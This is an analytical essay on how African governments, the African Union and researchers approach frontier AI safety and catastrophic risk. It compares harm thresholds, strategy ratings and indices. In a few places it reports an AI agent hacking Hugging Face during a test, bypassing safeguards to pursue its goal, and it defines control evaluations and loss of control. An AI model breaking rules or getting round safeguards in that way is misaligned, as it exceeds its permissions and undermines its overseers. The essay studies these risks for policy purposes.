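# African engagement with frontier AI safety and catastrophic risk

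## Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and Africa's position

Frontier AI safety is the branch of AI research and policy that deals with the most capable general-purpose models and the large-scale harm they could do. Governments took it up seriously in 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. African states, universities and civil-society groups have since joined the discussion. Their position is awkward because African hospitals and other institutions use these models more every year, but companies on other continents build them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, concluded that African stakeholders had little influence over the rules then taking shape.

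### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Astra, the subject of OpenAI's September 2026 safety statement, *Path to Astra*. The boundary moves whenever someone builds a stronger model, which makes it hard to use in law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* therefore defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under this definition, an outdated model remains a frontier model permanently, and a very capable model trained with less computation could be excluded.

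*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as thousands of deaths. The standard example is a biological weapon attack in which someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model's help to make and release a pathogen they could not otherwise have produced. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. COVID-19 killed millions of people and humanity recovered, so a pandemic of that size is catastrophic but not existential. AI systems permanently taking control from people would be existential. Writers often treat existential risk as a type of catastrophic risk, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first edition of its safety policy, where catastrophic risk "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

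*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, during a test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (October 2026) reported that the case drew attention to the way advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing an assigned goal. Misalignment need not end in disaster, and most disasters that people worry about do not require it. It can lead to disaster through loss of control, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI lists misalignment first among the possible causes of loss of control.

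A *safety evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. For example, OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws. In a propensity evaluation, testers give the model a choice between actions and watch which it takes by default. Control evaluations measure whether a model's safeguards hold, on the assumption that the model is trying to get round them.

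Such a test can prove only a limited amount. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some evaluations help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but that passing them does not show that it has. The company also treats any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Even ruling out a dangerous level therefore seems provisional, since a model may fail a test only because the testers did not push it hard enough.

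### How large a harm counts

Definitions of a catastrophe differ more than tenfold in the number of deaths and about a hundredfold in financial damage. Several have changed since 2025, so figures in recent papers are already out of date.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to describe catastrophic risk in terms of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. Ireri and colleagues quote that wording, but it no longer appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. In a footnote, the company now says it uses the term in its "plain meaning". It gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, with no figures for deaths or damage.

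OpenAI kept numerical thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The thresholds may change, though, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

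Legislators have set much lower thresholds for catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines it as any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute substantially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, originally set the threshold at one hundred people or one billion dollars. She signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The current text uses California's figures and, like SB 53, counts only harm from a single incident. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

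| Text | Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | July 2026 | no figure | no figure |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | more than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
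| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | December 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | March 2026 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |

OpenAI appears twice because it uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. It wrote the governance framework to comply with Californian and European law, and says there that its Preparedness Framework may define the term differently.

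Each definition depends on more than the size of the harm. The amended New York act covers only three mechanisms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. If people used a model to write and spread ethnic hate speech and a massacre followed, the New York definition would not cover it, however many died, because people directed the campaign and it involved none of the listed weapons. Much of what worries African writers on AI is closer to this example than to a rogue model.

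Monetary thresholds also suit African countries poorly. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is more than the annual output of most African states, so even a total economic collapse in one of them could fall short of it. Ireri and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their threshold at 5% of a country's GDP.

### Three classes of risk

The International AI Safety Report, an expert evidence review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, sorts risks by origin, whereas harm thresholds sort them by size. Segun and colleagues use the three classes in the report's 2025 edition.

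- **Malicious use** is deliberate misuse. OpenAI reported banning the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used the model to generate political comments around Ghana's presidential election.
- **Malfunction** covers harm from a system's own technical failings, with no ill will on anyone's part. The break-in at Hugging Face belongs here, and so would a diagnostic tool that misreads scans.
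- **Systemic risks** come from the wider effects of AI on society, for instance when many people lose their jobs within a few years or a country comes to depend on a few foreign suppliers.

The classes do not distinguish harms by scale. A forged audio clip and an engineered pandemic both count as malicious use, so African authors can adopt the scheme and still write mostly about harms that would never reach a Californian threshold. Segun and colleagues also separate immediate operational risks from remote, potentially catastrophic ones.

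The term "systemic risk" causes confusion because it has different meanings in different documents. In European law, and in the framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with it, the term refers to large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the International AI Safety Report, it refers to diffuse social effects. An African official who asks for attention to systemic risk may mean unemployment, while a European regulator thinks the official means bioweapons.

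### Why the question is live

Developers' own documents from 2026 describe dangerous capabilities that already exist, at least for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework. The company wrote that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's policy names four capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research itself. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, because pausing while other developers continued might leave the world less safe. Later in the year OpenAI's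 leaders proposed common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported. These companies have products to sell, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the policy institute GovAI, observed that Anthropic's new risk reports still rest largely on self-reporting. The companies' statements are therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But a government that waits for disinterested evidence will depend on tests that, for the most part, only the companies and a few public bodies can run.

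*AI safety institutes* test advanced models and study their risks on behalf of governments, so that officials do not depend entirely on what developers tell them. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lists cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its research priorities. Segun and colleagues name similar bodies in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. They found none in Africa in 2025, although Kenya belongs to the international network of such institutes.

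### Africa's position

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware, and the legal definition gives a sense of how much. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10¹¹ seconds to reach New York's 10²⁶, or some 3,200 years. To finish in ninety days (7.8 million seconds) a developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 13,000 chips,

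all running at full speed without a pause. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so the true number is higher, and the leading models go beyond the legal minimum.

Segun and colleagues count compute scarcity among Africa's distinctive risks. Ireri and colleagues compare the safety policies of three frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which is African. Foreign companies also own much of the infrastructure being built on the continent. Segun and colleagues cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa, and Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. The Huawei figure is planned spending and does not show how many chips suitable for training will arrive, and a country can host data centres for uses such as storing bank records without producing AI models.

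Most African governments are therefore buyers and users of frontier AI. Segun and colleagues argue that its risks may be more severe in Africa because of existing vulnerabilities, even where fewer people use AI. This is plausible, but it is inferred from weak infrastructure and institutions, and nobody has yet measured it for catastrophic harms. Preparation is easier to measure, and only 26.8% of the states that Segun and colleagues assessed showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

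Users also have limited access to information. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, which officials in Accra or Nairobi can read. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to an office in New York within seventy-two hours, but the public has no right to see these reports, and the office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

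A single African country has little leverage over companies of this size, so many proposals turn to the African Union, the organisation of the continent's 55 states. Segun and colleagues see its role as coordinating African governments so that they carry more weight in global negotiations. The Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, allows its assembly of heads of state to impose sanctions on members that ignore its decisions. But a treaty the Union adopts binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Its convention on cyber security and data protection, adopted in 2014, came into force in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. The Continental AI Strategy of 2024 is a policy document, which no state has to ratify. It can guide national laws, but it cannot oblige a member to pass one or a company in California to hand over a model for testing.

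This position raises the questions of why catastrophic risk has ranked low among African priorities, who in Africa works on it anyway, and what African participation in the international bodies that deal with it has changed.

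## How African governments rank AI risks, and why

African governments write about AI mainly as a means of development. The risks they discuss are mostly disinformation, privacy breaches, biased systems and job losses. The evidence for this ranking is fairly good, but there is little evidence about its causes, and some of the most common explanations fit the facts less well than they seem to.

### Strategies and speeches

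Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, collected two sets of official texts. The first contains 35 speeches, press releases and public statements on AI that the African Union and ten governments issued between 2023 and 2026. The second contains the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union, as they stood in mid-2026. Nine countries appear in both sets. Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and rated it by hand, because official statements centred on AI were too few, and too different in length and language, for topic-sorting software to give stable results.

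The ratings cover the tone of the documents, how strongly a government presents AI as a driver of growth and better public services, and how prominent its safety concerns are. The strategies are also rated on institutional detail, such as monitoring and enforcement. "Safety" includes ethics, governance and risk management of any kind, so a government can get a high safety rating by writing at length about data privacy without mentioning a catastrophe. To see which dangers governments had in mind, Iluobe and Selvan separated present harms, which they call "proximate", from structural risks. Structural risks are the longer-term dangers of AI-enabled power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker human oversight, and misalignment.

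All thirteen strategies received a high rating for development emphasis. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda wants to become the continent's AI hub, and Ethiopia hopes to be a centre of excellence. The safety ratings vary much more.

| Safety in the strategy | Countries (safety in speeches and statements in brackets) |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco (high), Nigeria (medium) |
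| Medium-high | Kenya (medium-high), Ghana (medium), Rwanda (medium), Ethiopia (low) |
| Medium | South Africa (medium-high) |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire (low), Zambia (low), Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal (no speeches in the sample) |

The African Union rates medium-high in both sets. Uganda, which appears only among the speeches, rates low.

Even where the safety rating is high, it mostly reflects concern about present harms. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. Kenya's lists labour displacement, the power of online platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies. Iluobe and Selvan judge that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI. Elsewhere they found little about concentrated power, the erosion of democracy, technological dependence or increasingly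 capable frontier models.

Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high on safety, level with Kenya's, but its public statements rate low. Iluobe and Selvan class the country as a "Development Champion", meaning that its leaders present AI as a source of growth and pay little attention to risk. Their essay opens with a headline from Ethiopia's state broadcaster quoting the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Public statements from Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda also rate lower than their strategies, but by less. Four countries rate the same in both, and South Africa's statements rate higher than its strategy.

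It is unclear whether strategies or speeches are the better guide to a government's priorities. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to be aspirational and may promise more than a government can soon deliver. But speeches depend on the occasion, and a minister addressing investors has good reason to talk about growth. Budgets would probably be a better guide than either, but the study does not cover them.

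The study's thirty-five statements come from eleven issuers, about three each, so a low rating for Ethiopia or Uganda may rest on very few texts. The researchers left out some material because of language and translation problems, and they report no check on whether a second reader would have given the same ratings. The paper also has small inconsistencies. The number of national strategies is twelve in the introduction and thirteen in the method section, and Nigeria is in an intermediate group on safety in the discussion, although the table rates its strategy high. These problems do not threaten the finding on development, on which all thirteen strategies agree, but they make any single country's safety rating weak evidence.

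The line between present harms and structural risks is also blurred. Platform power and data colonialism sound much like the concentrated power and dependence that Iluobe and Selvan call structural, yet the two researchers cite Kenya as a leading example of attention to present harms. An engineered pandemic fits neither category well, since it has not happened and has more to do with misuse than with power or oversight. The study is therefore decent evidence that governments say little about structural risks, but only indirect evidence on catastrophic misuse. Iluobe and Selvan write in their findings that structural risks receive "little attention" and in their conclusion that these risks get "no attention at all", but their ratings support only the milder wording.

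They also think governments should give structural risks more weight. They thank participants in a 2026 London conference of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems. A reader who worries less about structural risks could accept every rating in the study and see nothing wrong with the ranking.

### Laws and programmes

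The Global Index on Responsible AI measures what countries have adopted and done as well as what their leaders say. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, produces it with researchers in each country. According to Open Data Kosovo's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), the first edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them African, with data from November 2021 to November 2023. The researchers found some activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of the 41 African countries, which is the source of the 26.8% figure that Segun and colleagues report. They found no evidence of any in the other 30.

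A country counted as having "some activity" if the researchers found even one government framework, government action or initiative by a non-state actor. A university project alone could qualify a country, so fewer than eleven governments may have acted.

Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds. Its framework was a passage in the Kenya Digital Masterplan that calls for a national AI plan and for assurance that AI systems are secure and well understood before they are widely deployed. Segun and colleagues describe similar texts in other countries. Rwanda's national policy recommends procurement guidelines for trustworthy AI, Morocco's human rights council promotes "Human Rights by Design", and a 2024 South African framework, published for comment, calls for cybersecurity protocols and ways to identify risks. These are sensible provisions for checking that a system works as intended and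 respects people's rights. As Segun and colleagues describe them, none covers models that could help someone build a weapon.

The Global Center on AI Governance released the second edition of its index in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, and its data run from November 2023 to the end of September 2025, so it misses policies from 2026. Africa's average score is 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, against a global average of 35. Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco are the only African countries above the global average. These figures come from the Center's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

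The release gives no new figure to compare with eleven in 41, but Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), a Moroccan press report on the index, lists five African countries with recent AI safety measures: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. The Center found that safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance worldwide, and that much of the growth was in technical safeguards.

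Most African rules have little legal force. The Center counted 170 cases in which an African framework covered one of the index's topics, and only 21% of them were legally enforceable. Le360 reports that, of all the African indicators in the index, nearly 80% had no specific regulation and fewer than 5% had fully binding coverage.

The Center's implementation figures are a better guide to priorities than its scores. African governments have put 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills into practice, a higher rate than the world average. For ethics and sustainability, the area African frameworks cover most extensively, the share is 20.45%. Governments seem to implement the parts of AI policy that promise employment and leave much of the rest undone.

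Disinformation and bias get more space than catastrophic risk in African documents, but that does not mean governments have them under control. Worldwide, only 49 of the 135 countries have any framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. In Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, the Center documented uses of AI that it classes as posing an unacceptable risk. It is far from clear that victims of deepfakes would be any better off if a ministry dropped catastrophic risk from its agenda.

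The index and the ratings by Iluobe and Selvan sometimes differ on a country because they measure different things. Egypt and Benin rank second and fifth in Africa on the index, yet their strategies rate low on safety. Côte d'Ivoire rates low in both its strategy and its speeches, although it is among the five countries with new safety measures. IDRC, the Canadian development research agency that helps fund the index, says the index's benchmarks are based on human rights. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026), Nigeria earned first place in Africa for its work on AI literacy and children's rights. A government can do well in either area without having considered catastrophic risks.

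### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's executive council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. Most of its fifteen action areas follow from its subtitle, "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". They cover AI in public services, farming, health and schools, support for start-ups, datasets, computing power, skills, and investment. Four areas deal mainly with risks or rules, and these are governance, information integrity, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security.

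The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) divides its main list of risks into four categories. Environmental risks include the energy and water that data centres consume. System-level risks are bias and breaches of privacy. Structural risks are job losses, gender inequality, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property, though Iluobe and Selvan use the term for a quite different list. Risks to African values cover hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misappropriation of indigenous knowledge.

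In a separate passage, the Union defines safe and secure systems as ones that unauthorised or malicious people cannot access, that do not leak data, and whose breaches are detected and repaired in time. This is a definition of cybersecurity, so a model could meet it and still explain to an authorised user how to culture a dangerous virus.

The passage then turns to threats from generative AI. It lists digital risks such as cyberattacks and fraud, risks to political systems, and physical risks as AI enters critical infrastructure and weapons. The Union took these from a British government paper attached to a discussion paper on frontier AI. So the drafters had some of the British material on frontier risks, and they chose mainly the threats to elections, public order and infrastructure. The passage on safety does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

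The African Union comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk when it addresses military AI. It warns that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to keep raising its threat posture in response to the other's. It also notes that African countries take little part in international talks on AI and security, and calls for more research on the subject. It tasks its commission with setting up an expert group, an annual conference, and African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI. That research could include catastrophic risks, though the Union does not name them.

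The Union did not always talk about AI in such practical terms. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) covers 99 of its policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, most of them general digital policies or communiqués in which AI was one subject among several. In early documents the Union called AI the last invention of humanity, and in 2017 it predicted that robotics and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would integrate all industries and maximise value creation. It discussed general intelligence from the start, but as a source of growth, and later replaced the idea with plans for particular sectors.

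Turobov also found growing concern about two dangers. From 2022 the Union warned that AI and mass data collection threatened journalists and press freedom. By 2024 it was describing autonomous weapons in African conflicts and calling for a legally binding agreement on them.

Some researchers who work on African AI safety criticize the emphasis on present harms. In Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo argued that African leaders seem to have given more attention to bias than to other risks. They thought other risks also needed urgent action, because highly capable AI could cause large-scale setbacks such as unparalleled manipulation and more damaging armed conflicts. The index and the ratings by Iluobe and Selvan suggest that leaders attend to a wider range of present harms than bias alone, but confirm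 that they rank the larger dangers lower.

### Testing the explanations

African governments put development above safety, and within safety they put present harms above catastrophic and structural risks. The reasons for the first ranking may not explain the second. Iluobe and Selvan, like Turobov, worked from documents, so their claims about officials' motives are inferences.

Poverty is one explanation. The African Union reported in 2024 that about 590 million Africans had no electricity. Iluobe and Selvan cite Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and philanthropist, who argues that Africa should not even discuss AI until it has electricity. On this account, governments will turn to AI safety once they have dealt with clinics, schools and power lines. In a related explanation reported by Le360, the index's researchers attribute the differences between countries to administrative, technical and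 financial capacity rather than political ambition, and point to a shortage of specialists who can assess algorithmic systems.

A lack of resources explains weak enforcement well, but it is a weaker explanation for silence about risks such as loss of control, because a ministry needs almost no money or staff to write a paragraph about them. The African Union also takes on subjects it lacks the money to address. Turobov's main finding is that the AU treats the lack of infrastructure as a reason to act, and publishes ambitious plans in the hope that money and institutions will follow.

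The safety ratings do not follow income either. Rwanda and Ethiopia are poorer per person than Egypt, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, yet their strategies rate medium-high and the other three rate low. Thirteen ratings are too few to settle whether income matters. Scarcity could still affect the ratings by limiting expertise, if a ministry with few AI specialists has nobody who follows the research on biological misuse. That is plausible, but I know of no study that confirms it.

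Iluobe and Selvan object to the luxury account, arguing that many AI harms are already present in Africa and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. Once a government has chosen its infrastructure, standards and suppliers, it will find them hard to change, so postponing safety means giving up options it may later want. This is a good argument that postponement would be a mistake, but it does not show that the luxury account is wrong about why governments postpone, since people often put off things they would do better to start at once.

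The wish to catch up with richer countries is the best-documented explanation for the first ranking. It appears in all thirteen strategies, and the high rate of implementation for labour and skills suggests that governments mean it. Iluobe and Selvan add that optimism about AI affects what officials think needs rules, so safety can come to look like an obstacle. They call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial", but ratings of speeches cannot establish that, and a small government that assigns its few AI specialists to risk assessment has fewer left to work on crop-disease apps.

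Catching up cannot explain the differences between countries. Nigeria's and Zambia's strategies have the same high rating for development, but one rates high on safety and the other low. Catching up also cannot explain the second ranking, because a government in a hurry to develop has no particular reason to prefer privacy law to biosecurity. The preference for opportunity is also not unique to Africa. Worldwide, the index found frameworks on reskilling in 72 countries and on protecting workers in only 39.

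Iluobe and Selvan explain the second ranking by the nature of the harms. Disinformation, bias and privacy breaches have identifiable victims who put pressure on governments, and officials can address these harms through laws they already understand. Politicians are often victims of deepfakes themselves. The harms from concentrated power or lost oversight are diffuse, uncertain and hard to legislate against.

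African cases of present harm are easy to find, though the evidence for them varies in quality. Segun and colleagues report that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. They also write that AI-altered audio spread false stories in Kenya's 2022 election, a claim that Iluobe and Selvan repeat. The source is a BBC article whose title refers to misinformation about academic qualifications, so AI's role is uncertain. Politicians can still react to a threat they believe in, even if the evidence is weak.

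The African Union wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, even though no ordinary domestic regulator can control them and foreign companies and states supply many of them. This is some evidence that governments do not attend only to harms that fit existing rules. The Union seems to want a treaty because it has seen these weapons, or something close to them, in use. According to statements Turobov quotes, warring parties in Libya routinely used autonomous weapons with outside support, and the Somali armed group al-Shabaab flew drones to watch the Union's own troops. Visible incidents appear to matter more than a convenient legal framework. If so, a serious AI-assisted attack on African soil would quickly change the ranking. But this is only one example, and surveillance drones are not autonomous weapons.

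Public opinion probably influences these rankings less than talk of political pressure suggests. The Global Center on AI Governance added questions on AI to the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which is nationally representative of people aged sixteen and over. From 3,095 interviews, it concluded that around two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited understanding of what "AI" means (*Annual Report 2025/2026*, 2026). Voters who barely recognise the term are unlikely to press a government over frontier models, and may not connect a forged recording with AI either. The pressure is more likely to come from journalists, activists and the politicians whom deepfakes target. The survey cannot show how worried Africans are about extreme risks from AI, and South Africans' answers to such a question would be hard to interpret when so many are unsure what AI is. The Center hopes to repeat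 the study in other African countries.

Africa's dependence on foreign frontier models may explain its governments' silence on catastrophic AI risk, but this is conjecture. Officials may ignore what they cannot control, and Iluobe and Selvan write that national parliaments and presidential palaces cannot govern structural risks alone. However, African governments have spoken up about the weapons in Libya, which they did not build either. Singapore has an AI safety institute even though the leading frontier developers are in other countries, which shows that a country can take an interest in these risks without a frontier developer of its own, though Singapore's wealth limits the comparison.

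Company influence on policy is the explanation with the weakest support. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that safety is neglected partly because of outside influence and incentives that favour adoption. They rely on a 2025 article by Khanal and co-authors, which makes a general argument about the growing power of large technology firms in policymaking and does not study African ministries. Technology companies are active in Africa. The Global Center's annual report lists training for African data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy, both with Google, and a project with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya in 2024. None of this shows that a company persuaded a government to drop a subject.

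It is unclear which way such influence would push. Developers of frontier models publish more about catastrophic risk than almost anyone, so a developer that wanted African officials to worry about biological weapons could easily supply the material. Kenya, which has a large Microsoft project, is among the governments that rate better on safety. Companies' interests also differ. A cloud provider that sells data centres has different interests from a laboratory that offers warnings and safeguards along with its models, and some firms are both.

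The ranking may also reflect who helps to write the documents. The African Union thanks UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for technical support with the Continental AI Strategy, and names Rachel Adams among the contributors. She heads the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the Global Index, and is the second author of the white paper by Segun and colleagues. The Center based the index partly on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. This small circle is mainly concerned with human rights and ethics, and it has shaped both the continent's strategy and the index by which others judge it.

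Policy advice from outside the circle often has a similar emphasis. *Priorities for Africa*, a brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, singles out technological dependence, harmful data extraction and exploitative work. Officials who draft a strategy from such material will write about those things. That would explain the low place of catastrophic risk even if nobody lobbied for it or deliberately decided that catastrophic risk matters less. But the acknowledgements show only who took part, and we would need early drafts or interviews with the drafters to learn whose ideas prevailed.

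## The argument over what AI safety should cover

Some African researchers think governments are right to worry most about present harms and that the international safety agenda should do the same. Others think this priority is a serious mistake. The two groups agree on more of the facts than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagree mainly about what "safety" should include and whether an African state can do anything useful about dangers that foreign companies create.

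### Risks of the model and risks of deployment

Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Her *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) divides AI risks into model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, attack computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks appear when an institution uses a system on people. Her examples of these include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, welfare software with no way to appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it in.

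She argues that safety institutes' tests miss much of the risk that Africans face. The institutes mostly test for model risks, but a model can pass all their tests and still hurt people later, because the outcome also depends on the courts, regulators and records around it. These are weaker in many African countries, so the same system can do more damage there. In her view, countries that rely on evidence from elsewhere will miss this risk too.

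Orembo's step from tests to deployment is sound. A test of whether a model helps with pathogens doesn't show whether it can translate a prescription, and she cites a United Nations scientific panel's report that machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides. She is also right that many safety rules depend on local institutions, since a company's transparency report protects people only if a journalist, regulator or court can act on it.

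Orembo's claim about scale has less support. She writes that for millions of people the technologies already threatening livelihoods are "far more ordinary" than frontier models, but she gives no counts and does not say where her credit and welfare examples come from. Such harms are probably much more frequent than AI-assisted attacks. But a body that looks for rare disasters will always seem misdirected if we count only harm that has already happened. She also calls deployment risks "existential", meaning that they slowly destroy livelihoods. Using the same word for these risks and for extinction makes the two seem to compete.

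It is also unclear whether a safety institute should do this work. Credit-scoring software is usually not a frontier model, and a central bank or data protection authority could examine it with quite different staff. Orembo calls frontier risks "legitimate concerns" and does not ask the institutes to drop their current work. She wants African bodies that can produce their own evidence, preferably through a regional institute. Her case for more testing in more places would hold even if the present institutes had the right priorities.

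The distinction between a model's flaws and its surroundings is also hard to maintain. A bad translation is a defect of the model, but it shows up only where people speak the language. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the death toll depends on laboratories, clinics and how quickly officials notice. If risk depends on local institutions, as Orembo says, that is true of pandemics as well as loans, which gives African governments a reason to study both.

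### Who counts as harmed

A more radical objection is that the safety field's definition of harm leaves some people out. Silva (2026), writing with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, tried to measure this in *Whose Safety?*. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. They infer that a field with this picture of humanity would count some harms as catastrophes but classify harm to Black people as "bias". They stated in advance which results would count against this inference.

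Their sample is 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Machine-learning conferences supplied 76.5% of them, language-processing conferences 21.1%, and AI ethics conferences 2.5%. A language model read every title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second pass kept only papers with safety or ethics as a main goal, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. It then coded each paper's methods, any harm to people that the abstract mentioned, and any treatment of race.

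Silva and Oduro found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six only in passing, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Almost all safety papers (94%) use automated metrics, and only about 1% study people. Of the 254 papers they found that focus on race, nearly all are on ethics, and only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

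The study concludes that the safety literature shows a "complete absence of attempts" to address anti-Blackness. The data support a slightly narrower claim. The model read only abstracts, so a paper that discusses race only in its body is counted as not addressing it, and the sample excludes reports from safety institutes and companies. The coding of which papers name Black communities looks reliable. A second model almost always agreed with it, and the four errors that a human check found were all papers that the study had missed.

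The sorting rule is a bigger problem. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition of safety that frontier developers use, and they classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. This rule excludes most work on race from the safety category before any papers are counted. They acknowledge this and rely on measures that do not depend on the labels, such as the three papers in 254. But those measures may only show that researchers who study racism prefer the words "bias" and "fairness".

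The gap is easier to accept than the study's explanation that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". A simpler explanation is that most safety abstracts mention no people. If safety papers named Black communities as often as ethics papers do, about 40 would name them. But only 246 safety papers mention harm to anyone. Among ethics papers that mention such harm, at most 2.3% name Black communities, and at that rate about six safety papers would. The study found none. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from safety abstracts not mentioning people, and the study's explanation could account for the rest.

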